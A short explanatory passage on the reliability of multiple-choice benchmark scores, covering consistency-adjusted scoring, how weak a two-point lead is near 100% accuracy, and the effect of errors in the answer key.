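*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes including the consistency of a model's answers in its score. Separate figures for accuracy and consistency would be easier to interpret, because a single adjusted score doesn't show whether a model lost marks because it didn't know the answers or because it answered inconsistently.

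Rankings are also less reliable when scores are close to 100%. A rival with 94% would have about twelve wrong answers, four more than Astra. Suppose only Astra is right on eight questions and only the rival is right on four. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time. The two-point lead would therefore be weak evidence that Astra is better, even if the option order stayed the same.

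Errors in the answer key also matter more. If eight of the 198 answers in the key were wrong, a test-taker who knew every correct answer would score 96%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers, either by luck or by remembering the published key.
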